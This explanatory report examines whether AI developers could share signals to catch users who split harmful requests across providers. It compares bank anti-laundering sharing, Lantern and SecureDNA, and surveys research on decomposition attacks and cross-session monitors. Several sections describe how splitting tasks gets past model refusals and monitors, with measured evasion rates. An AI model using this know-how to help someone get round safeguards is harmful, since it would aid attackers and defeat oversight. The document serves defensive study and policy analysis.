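The Bank for International Settlements describes this as finding up to three times as many launderers, but that figure compares pooled machine learning with separate banks using fixed rules. A bank that adopted machine learning and shared nothing would already have found twice as many. Pooling then raised the share found from above 50% to about 75%, which is still a considerable gain. Disguising the payments reduced detection only slightly, since the best model found about 80% when it could see all of them undisguised.

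Whether a method reveals networks of launderers matters more for split requests than the percentages do. When banks trained a model together without sharing their records, they recognised more individual launderers but could miss the links between them. The cross-border pool showed those links best. Deposits of $9,000 at three banks look suspicious only when they are linked, so the arrangement that moved the least data was also the weakest against splitting.

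Real banks would probably do worse, because the invented payments had no missing details, every bank recorded them in the same format, and no laundering scheme lasted more than 14 days. The researchers had also marked every launderer in the training data, whereas a bank seldom learns which of its suspicions were right. They called for long trials with real data, and the project's next phase began in July 2025 with a request for case studies and a plan for real-world tests. The methods the researchers tried in 2023 did not include the kind of private matching that Northside and Riverside used.

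### Lantern and the links between platforms

Online platforms already pool signals about real people, with less secrecy. The Tech Coalition, an industry alliance, launched Lantern in 2023 to help companies find child sexual exploitation that spans several services. An abuser may meet a child in a game, move the conversation to a messaging app and take payment through a third service. Each company sees only the activity on its own service.

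By the end of 2025, 31 companies had joined Lantern, including three financial institutions. According to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*, they shared 983,602 signals that year.

| Signal | Number shared in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Web addresses | 574,702 |
| Hashes, such as those of known images | 369,230 |
| Keywords and prompts for generative AI | 32,729 |
| Account information | 6,941 |

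Plain hashing works for images even though it fails for e-mail addresses, because nobody can list every possible photograph. A company can search for a known image without anyone sending it the image. But Lantern members can look at the signals that others upload, through a system that Meta built and hosts, so Lantern as a whole isn't private matching. Each signal carries at least one tag from an agreed list, such as sadistic exploitation. Lantern does not close accounts automatically, and its rules require members to investigate for themselves before they act.

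Members reported that Lantern led them to act against 31,504 accounts, 27,646 web addresses and 17,778 pieces of content in 2025. These figures exclude action already taken by the companies that sent the signals. Reporting is voluntary and 26 companies took part, so the true figures may be higher. Nobody outside the companies appears to have checked how many of the accounts belonged to innocent people.

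Pooling signals helped in one case where Meta was helping police investigate the sale of abuse material. Meta passed signals to other members, and Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, used them to find 18 connected accounts, which it closed and reported. The Tech Coalition says the payments would have been hard to recognise as part of this trade without the signals. Police later made several arrests.

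Lantern has had more trouble with the signals that best link people. Account information made up less than 1% of the total in 2025, and the Tech Coalition reports a year-on-year decline that it wants to reverse. Some signals also arrive after the receiving company has already dealt with the account. Before the launch, members told BSR, a consultancy that assessed the programme's effects on human rights, that signals often lacked the context needed to understand or trust them.

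TikTok's American arm joined the programme in September 2026, according to MediaPost's *TikTok Joins Child-Harm Protection Platform Lantern* (2026). The Tech Coalition planned to bring in more companies that offer AI products during 2026. The AI-related signals it counted in 2025 were all web addresses from social media companies, mostly for services that create fake nude images. An AI developer could block or report such a link as easily as any other company, but a link is something two companies can both recognise.

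### Subtasks that share no text

These systems all detect repeated items, such as an address held by two banks, a fragment that matches part of a known virus, or an image that appears on two platforms. The man who wants to break into the water company's network asks about pump controllers in one conversation, a script in another and an email in a third. The conversations have no sentence in common, so a private comparison would correctly find no match.

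SecureDNA handles small changes by calculating in advance up to 10 million variants of its controlled sequences. This approach would fail for ordinary language because there are too many ways to ask how a pump controller works. Even a perfect list of rewordings would only find people asking the same question, and the parts of a split request are different questions.

Developers could match accounts instead, using e-mail addresses, telephone numbers or payment cards. This would find the man if he used one card for all three subscriptions, but miss him if he used a different card for each. It would also wrongly link people in a family or office who share a card.

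The developers would also have to decide whose details to enter. Entering only users they already suspect would miss the person who splits his requests between them, while entering everyone would mostly show that many people use more than one AI model. A list of weakly suspected users might work better. Suppose two developers have 30 million users in common and each lists one user in a thousand. If the lists were independent, about 30 people would appear on both by chance. In practice there would be far more, because innocent users such as security consultants would trigger both developers' filters for the same reason.

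The intermediary could also match the kinds of tasks people bring. Each developer would label conversations with codes from a shared list, with entries such as "industrial equipment" or "network scanning", and the intermediary would look for a person whose codes form a worrying combination across developers. This method is better suited to detecting split requests because the codes describe the parts of a plan even when the wording differs.

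Its errors are harder to control, though. Software has to choose the codes and will sometimes choose wrongly. Broad codes would also match the water company's own maintenance engineer, who probably asks about all three subjects in a normal week. Narrow codes would miss anyone who divided the task in a way the list didn't cover. SecureDNA can compare fragments with a virus whose whole sequence is known, but for most harmful tasks nobody has a complete list of the ways to divide them.

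Codes would also need stronger protection than e-mail addresses. If the common list had 500 codes, anyone could instantly hash all 500 and look for matches, so the developers would need something like SecureDNA's keyservers from the start. The codes are also useless unless they are attached to an account, so this method would have all the errors of account matching as well as its own.

A match of either kind would only tell the developers where to look. Before refusing anyone, an employee would have to read the conversations, and would probably need to know what the man had asked elsewhere. For AI developers, no law like section 314(b) protects that second exchange. (Whether privacy law treats hashed details as personal data is a separate problem.)

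### Who would run it, and who could check

The intermediaries described here have different owners. SecureDNA belongs to a non-profit foundation, Lantern belongs to an association of the companies that use it, and ARI's log would belong to the government or its contractor. AI developers would probably prefer an association like Lantern's, since they already have one in the Frontier Model Forum. But an association that answers to its members has less reason to publish their mistakes.

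Cryptography reduces the need to trust the operator but doesn't remove it. Three of SecureDNA's five keyservers would have to collude to misuse the key. But Sherman and colleagues found that the foundation is still the single root of trust, because it generates the key, issues the master certificates and distributes the software. Someone who took over the foundation would not need to corrupt the servers individually.

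Lantern's members must complete training and a review every year. BSR recommended adding an advisory board and, as the programme matures, considering third-party audits and access for trusted researchers. The Tech Coalition has since asked BSR to review how Lantern handles AI-generated material and financial institutions. This scrutiny is useful, but the Tech Coalition chooses who does the review and what it covers.

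An intermediary that can't read its own records is also harder to audit. An auditor could plant test records to see whether the system finds them, count the matches, and inspect the code, including the monitoring code that SecureDNA keeps private. But checking whether every entry on a secret list belongs there would be much harder. SecureDNA's designers see it as an advantage that scientists could add a new threat without the operators learning what it was. A wrongful entry on a list of viruses delays somebody's research. If the list held people's accounts, a developer could add a troublesome journalist, and neither the intermediary nor the journalist could tell.

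## The case against sharing suspicions between competitors

If several AI developers acted on one secret list of suspects, an innocent person on it could lose every account at once and never learn why. Opponents of sharing don't think companies should have this power over customers they compete for. They still have to explain how anyone would catch a person who splits a request across providers. Some would ask a public authority to put together the pieces of a split request, because it can investigate people and has to answer to the courts. Others would restrict the dangerous pieces, so that nobody needs to put them together.

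### Leaving the joining to a public authority

Gene synthesis companies already come close to following the first of these views, since they seldom warn one another about a customer but do report some customers to the FBI. *Understanding Debanking*, a study of account closures from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, raises a similar concern about companies doing police work. It calls on Congress to reform a system that has "deputized financial institutions as law enforcement investigators".

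Section 314 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which lets banks share suspicions with each other, also gives the authorities a way to ask banks about a suspect. Under Section 314(a), an investigator can send the suspect's name through FinCEN to financial institutions across the US, which must search their records for it.

Suppose a detective suspects that a woman who deposited $9,000 at each of three banks is laundering cash for a drug gang. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Information sharing between government agencies and financial institutions*, his agency must certify in writing that it reasonably suspects her on credible evidence. It must also supply details like her date of birth and address, so that banks don't confuse her with someone of the same name. In a laundering case, the agency must also certify that the matter is significant and that it has failed to find the information by ordinary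 methods, according to FinCEN's *Supporting Statement*, a document on the programme's purpose and costs.

FinCEN posts new names on a secure website every two weeks, and institutions have two weeks to report any match (FinCEN, 2025). They search for accounts the person has held in the past year and other transactions in the past six months. Northside, Riverside and Hilltop each tick a box beside her name, and banks that find no match don't reply. The detective now knows that she has accounts at three banks, but a match is only a lead. He needs a subpoena or some other legal process to see the records of her deposits.

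None of the three banks learns what the others answered. A public official combines their answers, and must meet a legal standard before seeing anyone's transactions.

In fiscal 2025, FinCEN used the procedure to handle 1,065 requests from 114 agencies, covering 6,883 subjects. All but 58 of the requests concerned money laundering. Institutions returned 64,259 positive responses, or about nine per subject, which suggests that one bank often sees only a small part of what a suspect does. Some of the nine may be false matches, though, and many law-abiding people also have accounts at several institutions.

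FinCEN's procedure sends a suspect's name to nearly 14,000 institutions, whereas Northside might share its suspicion with only one other bank. The rule doesn't require institutions to turn the suspect away, but it lets them consider the request when deciding whether to open or keep an account, and it forbids them to reveal that FinCEN asked. A suspect could therefore lose an account without learning why, as could someone named by another bank. The main advantage over private sharing is that an agency must certify its evidence before the name goes out. One person who commented on the programme in 2025 thought this was not enough and that the information should require a warrant. Six organisations asked FinCEN to include more identifying details in each request, to reduce false matches.

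Supporters of private sharing reply that the procedure can't start until somebody suspects the woman, and no detective has her name if she behaves normally at all three banks. The procedure is also slow. A money mule's account is empty by the evening, but a name may wait up to two weeks for the next posting and another two for the answers.

Public authorities can act faster when a victim alerts them. Through a separate programme for recovering stolen funds, FinCEN received reports of $362.6 million in losses in fiscal 2025, and its partners froze about half of that money. But that programme relies on victims to report suspicious activity, and an AI developer that has answered a harmless question has no reason to report it.

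An authority that waits for reports, such as the FBI, has the same difficulty, because it can only connect the reports it receives. In Edison and colleagues' 38-company test, no company reported the orders to law enforcement, not even the eight that later received undisguised ones.

It isn't clear which authority would ask AI developers about suspects. Section 314(a) applies only to financial institutions. CISA accepts voluntary reports of AI security incidents, but it is not a law enforcement agency. The FBI seems the more natural choice, since it investigates crimes and already takes reports about DNA orders. Its agents can serve a subpoena or warrant on one developer at a time, but they have no equivalent of FinCEN's website for asking every developer at once whether it knows a suspect.

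Congress could create a system in which the FBI sends AI developers the names of suspects. Developers would report only whether they had a matching account, and an agent would need a warrant to read the conversations. This would protect innocent users better than most kinds of sharing between companies, but accounts would be hard to match. Banks complain of false matches even though they verify their customers' names and collect their tax numbers, while an AI developer may know a user only by an email address and a payment card. The system also wouldn't catch someone planning to break into a water company's network until the FBI had heard of him, which might not happen until after the attack.

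### Restricting the dangerous pieces

If the law required every provider to stop any dangerous piece it saw, the number of providers a customer used would matter much less. Edison, Toner and Esvelt want this for DNA. At present, a laboratory that holds an intact select agent must register with the government, vet its staff and keep strict inventories, but anyone may buy the fragments. Their proposal would bring the fragments under the same regulations in a new category, Tier III, with much lighter requirements.

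Under the plan from Edison and colleagues, no company would have to tell a competitor anything. A researcher would log in to the existing federal website, enter the sequences she needs, and either describe her project or upload an existing approval from her institution. The website would issue an electronic certificate for her to send with her order. The company's software would check the certificate, and the company would not ship without one. The rule would cover short pieces that together match a substantial stretch of a controlled sequence. Edison and colleagues suggest 200 letters as a possible threshold and believe the health secretary could make the change without a new law. They also want regular test orders to check that companies comply.

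Some of the burden would fall on ordinary research. A laboratory that works on influenza vaccines would have to register its sequences, and a student who changed an experiment might have to update the registration before placing the next order. Companies that treat their sequences as trade secrets would have to enter the regulated ones on a government website. Edison and colleagues designed the registration to be quick but don't estimate how long it would take. Few people may be affected, since SecureDNA's designers expect only about 50 customers a day worldwide to need authorisation, but those customers would include many of the researchers who study dangerous viruses.

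In *It shouldn't be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments*, Esvelt warns that even a minor attack with synthetic DNA would lead to "crippling restrictions on research". A biologist who dislikes paperwork might reasonably accept a short form now to avoid much longer ones later, though the reason to accept it weakens if the form grows.

Restricting the pieces does not remove the need for pooled detection, though. France's rule covers only fragments longer than 500 nucleotides, so the shorter ones in the test would have escaped it, and any other threshold would also leave shorter fragments uncovered. Edison and colleagues, who make the best case for controlling the pieces, therefore end their plan with a worldwide system for tracking orders of regulated fragments across companies and borders, perhaps run by SecureDNA. They want someone to compare orders, but not the companies themselves.

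They would begin with viruses that the health department regulates, and their reasons show why the approach is hard to apply to AI. These viruses can spread on their own once made, so stopping one misuse could save many lives. The viruses also form a well-defined set, and their genomes don't tolerate much change, which makes it hard to disguise a piece and still have it work.

Harmful subtasks for an AI model have almost none of these properties, since nobody can list them all and anyone can reword them. Legitimate demand is also far greater. Requiring people to register before requesting a script that lists the devices on a network would inconvenience network administrators, and it would hardly slow down someone planning to attack a water company, who could register as an administrator.

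A narrower rule might catch some pieces of some plans. Developers could ask for credentials before helping with the few subjects that hardly anyone outside a specialised laboratory needs, such as troubleshooting the production of a dangerous virus.

Controls on physical materials may also help against split AI requests. Edison and colleagues note that language models can suggest ways around screening and answer questions about laboratory work. Someone who collected such answers from three developers would still need the DNA, and a company that demanded a certificate could stop the plan without knowing that AI was involved. The attack on the water company involves no comparable material to control, because the answers are nearly all the man needs.

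### Suspicion without a hearing

Neither alternative would catch everything, and a supporter could fairly argue that the gaps justify sharing. The remaining objection is that sharing punishes people who have had no chance to defend themselves. This has long happened in Britain, where banks share a list of suspected fraudsters.

When a bank suspects a customer of fraud, it can record a "marker" on a list run by Cifas, a membership body. Hundreds of other banks, lenders, insurers and telephone companies will see the marker when the customer applies to them. It lasts up to six years. Members are supposed to make their own decisions, but Lipson writes in *Locked out*, an investigation for the consumer group Which?, that many are likely to reject anyone who has a marker. The bank doesn't have to tell the customer about the marker, so some people discover it only after several companies have refused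 them a mortgage or a telephone contract.

In 2022–23 the official ombudsman for financial complaints received at least 1,155 complaints that mentioned Cifas, and it was upholding about 31% of them. In one case Lipson describes, the bank had not considered whether the supposed fraudster was himself the victim of identity theft, and it paid him £100. Some banks did much worse than average, at least for a while. Which? reported that in two successive years the ombudsman disagreed with TSB in more than half of the complaints about its markers.

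Cifas answers that these cases are very few compared with the 409,000 that its members recorded in 2022, and that it prevented £1.6 billion of fraud that year. If the ombudsman upheld 31% of 1,155 complaints, that makes about 360 mistakes, or fewer than one for every thousand cases recorded. But this rate understates the errors, because it counts only people who found out about the marker, failed to persuade the bank, and went to the ombudsman. The 31% overstates them, because people with a good case are more likely to complain. The true error rate probably lies somewhere in the very wide range between the two.

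There is more American evidence, but it is less relevant to sharing. In October 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) published a report on "debanking", or closing or refusing accounts, at nine large banks. Brown (2026), in *Top regulator says big banks rejected customers over politics*, describes cases on both sides of politics. Capital One turned away organisations that supported abortion rights and a gun rights group. At JPMorgan Chase, employees repeatedly refused a conservative retailer and later altered internal records to remove references to its politics. The OCC could not establish how common such cases were. It accepted that rules against money laundering can justify a refusal, but warned that banks could use them as a "pretext".

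These were mostly decisions by single banks about their own reputations. In its preliminary findings, the OCC (2025) quoted one bank that restricted industries whose activities were legal but "contrary to [the bank's] values". That bank was not acting on a tip from another bank. The cases are still relevant to sharing, because a bank that keeps its motives out of its own files could also hide them from a competitor. A second bank that received a warning about the retailer would see a compliance concern and have no reason to suspect a political motive.

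The Cato Institute thinks banks seldom close accounts for political reasons. Only 35 of 8,361 complaints about closed accounts that Reuters reviewed mentioned politics, religion, conservatives or Christians. Cato mainly blames the law against money laundering. Banks close accounts that have attracted too many SARs because they risk enormous fines if the customer turns out to be a criminal, and one of the most common reasons for filing a SAR is a transaction close to $10,000. A restaurant whose weekend takings are often just under that amount could lose its account this way. Banks do have the incentive Cato describes, but its account of the causes may be one-sided, because it campaigns for less financial regulation and relies on public cases.

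Nobody knows how many Americans lose accounts unfairly, because regulators don't require banks to report closures in a standard form, according to American Banker's *How big of a problem is debanking?*. It is also hard to say how much sharing would add to the problem, because banks can turn away the same people without sharing any information. In 2018 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, estimated that about 80% of banks near the Mexican border had limited or refused accounts for high-risk customers because those customers drew closer oversight. The banks all faced the same rules and made these decisions separately.

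### How one error spreads, and what could repair it

Sharing can make one bank's suspicion look like the independent findings of several. Suppose the woman's $27,000 came from the sale of her late father's furniture. Northside tells Riverside and Hilltop that it suspects her. Riverside closes her account without asking any questions and mentions this to Hilltop. Hilltop now believes that two banks have found something, although Riverside had only Northside's word for it. By the time she applies to a fourth bank, three refusals look like strong evidence, but they all rest on one question she asked a teller. If Northside's investigator later sees the receipts, he can clear her at Northside, but section 314(b) doesn't require him to tell anyone else.

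The British scheme has some protection against this. Section 314(b) has very little.

| | Cifas markers | Suspicions shared under section 314(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The bank should let the customer explain first, but need not tell them it has recorded a marker | Not required |
| Expiry | Up to six years | No limit |
| Correction | The bank can remove the marker for every member at once | No duty to correct what other banks received |
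| Appeal | To the bank, then Cifas, then the ombudsman | No procedure, and the safe harbour protects a bank that met its conditions from liability to the customer |

Notifying customers would prevent the simplest errors. HSBC once recorded a marker against a man who had left an old address off an application. The Financial Ombudsman Service found that he hadn't needed to include it and that the bank should have asked him about it before recording anything. But notice also warns the guilty, which is why the law keeps suspicious activity reports secret. The Cato Institute would repeal that secrecy so that banks could explain why they had closed an account. A less drastic rule would let a bank delay notice during an investigation but not withhold it indefinitely.

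Expiry limits the damage from undetected errors. Six years may suit a proven fraud, but it is far too long for a weak suspicion, which should expire within months unless new evidence supports it.

Corrections work only if the sender records who received each warning. Each warning should also include its original source. Hilltop would then have known that Riverside was repeating Northside's warning and could have counted the two as one.

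An appeal needs somebody outside the companies who can see the evidence. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Fraud markers* sets a demanding test for banks, which need reasonable grounds to believe that somebody committed or attempted a crime, and evidence that is "clear, relevant and rigorous". The ombudsman may ask for call recordings and six months of statements. But it can examine only the bank that recorded the marker, not the agency that runs the list. Even when the customer wins, a bank that closed an account unfairly usually pays compensation instead of reopening it.

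AI developers could copy all four protections, and an innocent user who was listed would lose less than someone who can't open a bank account anywhere. But a question about pump controllers is not clear or rigorous evidence of anything, so a developer that followed the British standard of evidence couldn't list the man for asking it. A standard strict enough to protect innocent users would therefore exclude most of the signals that might reveal a split request.

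The developers could avoid this by having an employee review an account after a weak signal, and closing it only if the company finds evidence that meets the stricter test. Lantern similarly requires its members to investigate for themselves before they act. This approach would spare innocent people the punishment, but an employee would still have read their conversations.

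## Would pooled signals reveal a split AI request?

Sharing suspicions has drawbacks that are hard to justify if it wouldn't catch anyone. The man who wants to break into the water company's network has asked one developer about pump controllers, a second for a script and a third for an email. To catch him, somebody has to notice some of these requests, link them to one person and recognise what they are for. Experiments suggest that linking is the hardest step. Software that is told which requests belong together can often work out their purpose. Without that information, it usually can't stop the man without also refusing honest technicians.

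### Whether anyone is doing this

OpenAI's reports on accounts it has banned include several groups that used more than one company's models. Its February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025), described groups, apparently from China, that seemed to have used or tried to use its models and those of "another U.S. AI lab". Its October report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), described using multiple models as increasingly common. One group, probably Russian, used ChatGPT to write prompts for videos that it apparently meant to make with other models. A Chinese-language group that used ChatGPT for phishing also asked it about automating more of the work with DeepSeek, though OpenAI couldn't tell whether the group did so.

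These groups seem to have chosen models for what each could do, rather than to avoid a refusal by splitting up a task. The October report's clearest example of splitting a task to avoid a refusal took place at a single company. ChatGPT refused a Russian-speaking malware developer's direct requests, so the developer asked for pieces of code that also had innocent uses and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI could see the pattern because the requests came from a small number of ChatGPT accounts.

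Brown and colleagues describe a similar case at Anthropic, where attackers broke a spying campaign into requests that each looked plausible. Anthropic found and banned the accounts but did not say how the attackers had spread the work among them. Some people who ask harmless-looking questions aren't trying to avoid a refusal. The man who set off a bomb in a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT, among other things, whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, and he may have asked simply because he wanted to know.

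A user can also take the whole task elsewhere. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, now prime minister. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the model refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The wider operation ran DeepSeek and Qwen models on its own computers, where no provider could have sent or received a signal.

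None of these cases shows someone splitting a harmful task among several developers to avoid refusals. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because a successful split would look like ordinary use to each developer and would not lead to a ban.

The October report shows that developers can sometimes link activity across companies. OpenAI used Anthropic's published report to connect an influence operation that Anthropic had exposed with one that OpenAI had banned the year before. In another case, somebody had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address reportedly also used to send phishing messages. OpenAI also gave indicators from the Russian malware case to unnamed "industry partners".

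### How often one part raises an alarm

Developers can only pool signals they have. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on how many signals there would be. They took 600 harmful aims, had a model turn each into five innocent-looking questions, and put the questions to eight other models. On average, the models answered 90% of the questions without reservation, partly refused 7% and refused 3% outright. GPT-5.2 answered fewer without reservation, partly refusing 19% and refusing 2% outright.

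Suppose every refusal, even a partial one, counts as a signal, and a person sends each of the five questions to a different developer. A match requires signals from at least two developers. If each question has a 10% chance of producing a signal, at least one developer will have one in about 41% of cases, but two or more will in only about 8%. If every developer's model refused, fully or partly, as often as GPT-5.2, those figures would be about 69% and 28%.

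This arithmetic treats the refusals as independent, but they would probably cluster in the most sensitive subjects, so pairs of signals would be more common there and rarer elsewhere. An innocent person who asked the same questions would trigger the same signals.

A signal also doesn't mean that the model withheld anything important. GPT-5.2 gave partial refusals, but its answers were still among the more useful for the harmful aims. Liao and colleagues also found that, within two model families, larger models tended to give answers that were more useful once combined, so the problem may grow as models improve.

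### What a developer can find in its own records

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that checking each model separately could miss the danger of using them together. They tested whether pairs of models could produce programs with deliberate security flaws. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B succeeded in 43% of attempts together, but neither succeeded in more than about 3% alone. Splitting the task but giving both halves to the same model hardly helped, so the gain came from combining a capable model with one less likely to refuse. Some other pairs gained much less.

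Anyone can download Llama 2 and run it privately, so only Anthropic would have had a record, and only of the harmless half. Pooled detection can't help with this kind of combination because it needs records from at least two providers.

Later experiments tested detection when one service holds all the records. Brown and colleagues, whose benchmark showed how much decomposition helps people get past GPT-5's refusals, measured how often a detector ranks a harmful example as more suspicious than a harmless one, where guessing would score 50%. One model scored 71% when it judged each request alone and 86% when it judged a user by up to 30 of the most suspicious requests in their history. Another model improved only from 76% to 79%. False alarms rose considerably when harmful users' histories consisted mostly of innocent requests.

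Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, compared three ways of delivering the same divided task to nine models. They used two tasks, one to assemble a phishing kit and the other concerning an incendiary device. They made 1,080 attempts and counted an attempt as successful if it produced at least half of what the task required.

| How the models received the parts | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| All in one message | 18.7% |
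| One after another in the same conversation | 26% |
| Each in a separate conversation | 37.4% |

The models refused less often when they were not shown the other parts of a request, though splitting it made little difference for GPT-5.4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Magnet is a detector that lists what users have obtained and ignores their stated intentions. If a user gets a copied login page on Monday and code for sending email on Thursday, it records both, and it flags the user once the list contains enough components of a known attack. Magnet caught 75.0% of attacks, compared with 44.6% for a detector that judged each conversation separately. A simpler method, which gave a model the 20 most suspicious messages from all of a user's conversations, caught 72.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from examining a user's conversations together, which both methods do.

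Magnet finds only attacks whose components an expert has already listed. Isak and Dressman also assumed that each attacker used only one account, and they left the use of several companies' models to future work.

Davis Brown also led a later study, *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), which did not assume that all requests came from one account. The researchers divided difficult hacking exercises among separate accounts at one simulated service. An ordinary monitor, which reads one conversation at a time, caught these attacks only about a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of attack. The researchers' own monitor groups conversations with related content, whichever accounts they come from. When a group contains enough mildly suspicious conversations, a language model reads them together and decides whether they form an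 attack.

With 100 innocent conversations for every harmful one, this monitor caught 65.8% of attacks while wrongly refusing something in 1.47% of innocent conversations. The ordinary monitor caught 55% with the same rate of wrongful refusals. Brown and colleagues found that the advantage narrows as innocent traffic grows, and a real service would have far more than 100 innocent conversations for each harmful one.

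Their monitor can link conversations without private matching, since requests with no sentence in common may still be about related things. Liao and colleagues' defence goes further and looks for questions that serve one purpose even when their subjects differ. For example, someone planning to sell fake concert tickets might ask about a ticket's security features, home printing and resale websites. A small model retrieves past questions that may belong with a new one, and a second model judges them together.

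They also tested the second model with questions they knew belonged together, the closest any of these experiments comes to pooled detection with perfect linking. Given a new question and one other part of the same plan, four different models recognised between 28% and 47% of harmful purposes. With five other parts, this rose to between 62% and 78%, so even the best model missed more than a fifth.

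Finding the related questions was harder. Among 50,000 real user questions, the model's first choice belonged to the right plan about 96% of the time. This fell to 77% when the collection also contained questions that looked similar but served other purposes. In the hardest version of the test, the five retrieval models Liao and colleagues compared ranked a true match first for 88–96% of questions from innocent plans but only 51–62% of those from harmful ones. These tests also had all the parts in the collection. If the man sent his other questions to a different company, no search of one developer's records will find them.

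### Why more conversations cannot replace linking

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a strong reason to doubt that developers could catch split requests just by pooling all of their conversations. It studies one service whose attackers use accounts that the service can't connect.

Suppose the three questions about the water company come from three new accounts. The accounts may all belong to the man, or they may belong to a pump technician, a network administrator and someone in the press office. The service's log is the same in both cases, so any rule based on the log must give the same result. A rule that blocks the script to stop the man also blocks it for the network administrator. A more capable model can't avoid this, because the cases differ in who receives the answers, and the log doesn't record that.

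The service's one advantage is that the man needs all three answers, so it can stop him by refusing just one part. But it doesn't know which request for that part is his, so it has to refuse everyone who asks for it.

Sun and colleagues calculated how many innocent requests a service would refuse in order to block split attacks. They built 91 programming tasks that AI models refuse when asked directly, but that a person could complete by collecting several innocent-looking pieces of code. The tasks needed 365 pieces in total. If one innocent person also asks for each piece, the service can stop every task by refusing everyone one piece from each. It then turns away 91 of the 365 innocent requests, or about 25%. If it refuses those pieces only half the time, it turns away half as many innocent people, but half of the attacks succeed.

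In general, the lowest possible success rate for attackers is 1 − B/D, where B is the number of innocent requests the service is prepared to refuse and D is the number it would have to refuse to stop every attack. Sun and colleagues collected 11,393 innocent requests for the same pieces and found that D was 1,998, or 17.5% of them. A service prepared to refuse 1% of them could therefore stop at most about 6% of attacks.

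They also tested what happens when a service groups requests in different ways, assuming it recognises perfectly what each request provides.

| How the service groups requests | Attacks that succeed | Innocent requests for the same pieces that it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps accounts separate, while attackers use new ones | 100% | None |
| Treats all users as one person | None | 22.34% |
| Knows who will combine the answers | None | None |

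With too little linking, the service never sees a complete set of pieces at one account. With too much, it sees complete sets everywhere, because strangers' requests add up to attacks that nobody is planning. (The 22.34% is higher than the theoretical minimum partly because the service has to decide as requests arrive.)

Partial information about identity can help a lot at first. If innocent users keep accounts that the service recognises and attackers always appear as newcomers, the service can stop every attack while refusing about 0.8% of innocent requests. But this protection weakens if attackers can try again. If the service refuses no more than 1% of innocent requests, 37% of attacks succeed when attackers get two attempts and 92% succeed when they get sixteen.

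Real detectors did worse than the theory allows. Sun and colleagues set limits for detectors of refusing at most 1% of innocent requests for the same pieces and 0.5% of unrelated requests. In their main test, the best usable detector within both limits let 97.6% of attacks through. A version of the monitor that groups related conversations did not stop any attacks.

That seems to contradict the 65.8% that Brown and colleagues reported, but the two studies used different innocent users. Brown and colleagues hid hacking exercises among ordinary programming and web conversations, so a monitor could succeed by noticing work that looked like hacking. In Sun and colleagues' study, innocent users wanted exactly the same code as the attackers. A real service has both kinds of user, so its monitor might well distinguish the man from people who want recipes but would struggle with technicians.

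How much this matters depends on how many innocent people ask for the same things. When Sun and colleagues included only one innocent request for each attack request, one detector held attackers to a 40% success rate on their first attempt, which rose to 84% with five attempts. Detection may therefore be more practical for subjects that few people ask about, such as producing a dangerous virus. The tasks and innocent requests were artificial, and nobody has published how often such requests overlap in real use.

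If three developers merged their logs without linking the accounts, the man's three questions would be mixed in with those of every technician who uses any of the three services. Payment cards, phone numbers and verified identities would give the developers information that isn't in the conversations, so matching account details looks more useful for catching split requests than pooling what people wrote.

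### What the developers would need to add

All of these detection results come from the records of a single service, real or simulated. None of the experiments tested what is needed to apply the results to several developers.

| Experiment | How it links requests | What several developers would need |
|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues' benchmark | One account for each user | An identifier that every developer recognises |
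| Isak and Dressman's Magnet | One account for each user | The same identifier, and a common list of the components of attacks |
| Brown and colleagues' monitor | Related content in different accounts | A pool of conversations, or of data derived from them |
| Liao and colleagues' retrieval | Questions that may serve one purpose | A bank of users' past questions that all of them can search |
| Sun and colleagues' study | Whatever account information the service has | Evidence of identity from outside the conversations |

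Magnet's method would disclose the least information, because developers could exchange lists of components instead of conversations. This is similar to having an intermediary match shared codes for kinds of task. But Magnet's method would work only if the man used details that link his three accounts. The two methods that don't need a common identifier would need nearly complete records.

### Fifty splitters among 50 million users

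Even with good linking, most of the people a detector flags may be innocent, because innocent users far outnumber the others. Suppose several developers have pooled their records for 50 million users, and 50 of those users are splitting harmful tasks. A detector that catches 80% of the 50 and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 40 of the people splitting tasks and about 50,000 innocent users.

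It finds 40 of the people splitting a task, but it also flags about 50,000 innocent people (0.1% of 50 million). About one in 1,251 of the people it flags is splitting a task.

If an employee spent ten minutes on each account, checking them all would take about 8,300 hours, which a large developer could afford. The greater harm would be to users' privacy, because employees would read the conversations of 1,250 innocent people for every real case they found.

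The error rates in the experiments are much higher than 0.1%. If the monitor that groups related conversations caught 65.8% of the people who split requests and wrongly flagged 1.47% of everyone else, about 735,000 flags would include 33 real cases, or roughly one in 22,000. The true ratio would probably be worse, because the 1.47% applies to conversations and most people have more than one.

Magnet's results have the same problem. Its published scores imply that about 95% of the scenarios it flagged were real attacks, but if half of its test scenarios were attacks, it also wrongly flagged about 3.6% of the innocent ones. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 1.8 million people out of 50 million.

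The number of splitters is the least certain part of the example. Liao and colleagues note that they lacked the private logs needed to estimate how common such attacks are. If there were 5,000 splitters instead of 50, the original detector would find 4,000 of them, and about 7% of its flags would be correct.

### When a second flag helps

A flag from another developer can greatly raise the odds that a user is a splitter. Before anyone flags the user, those odds are about one to a million. A splitter has an 80% chance of being flagged and an innocent user has a 0.1% chance, so one flag multiplies the odds by 800, to about 800 to a million, or one to 1,250.

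If a second developer's detector is equally accurate and makes unrelated mistakes, its flag multiplies the odds by 800 again, to 640,000 to a million. In numbers of people, both detectors flag 32 of the 50 splitters and only about 50 innocent users. That leaves 82 accounts to check, of which 39% are real cases. (This assumes that everyone uses both services and that the developers can match every account correctly.)

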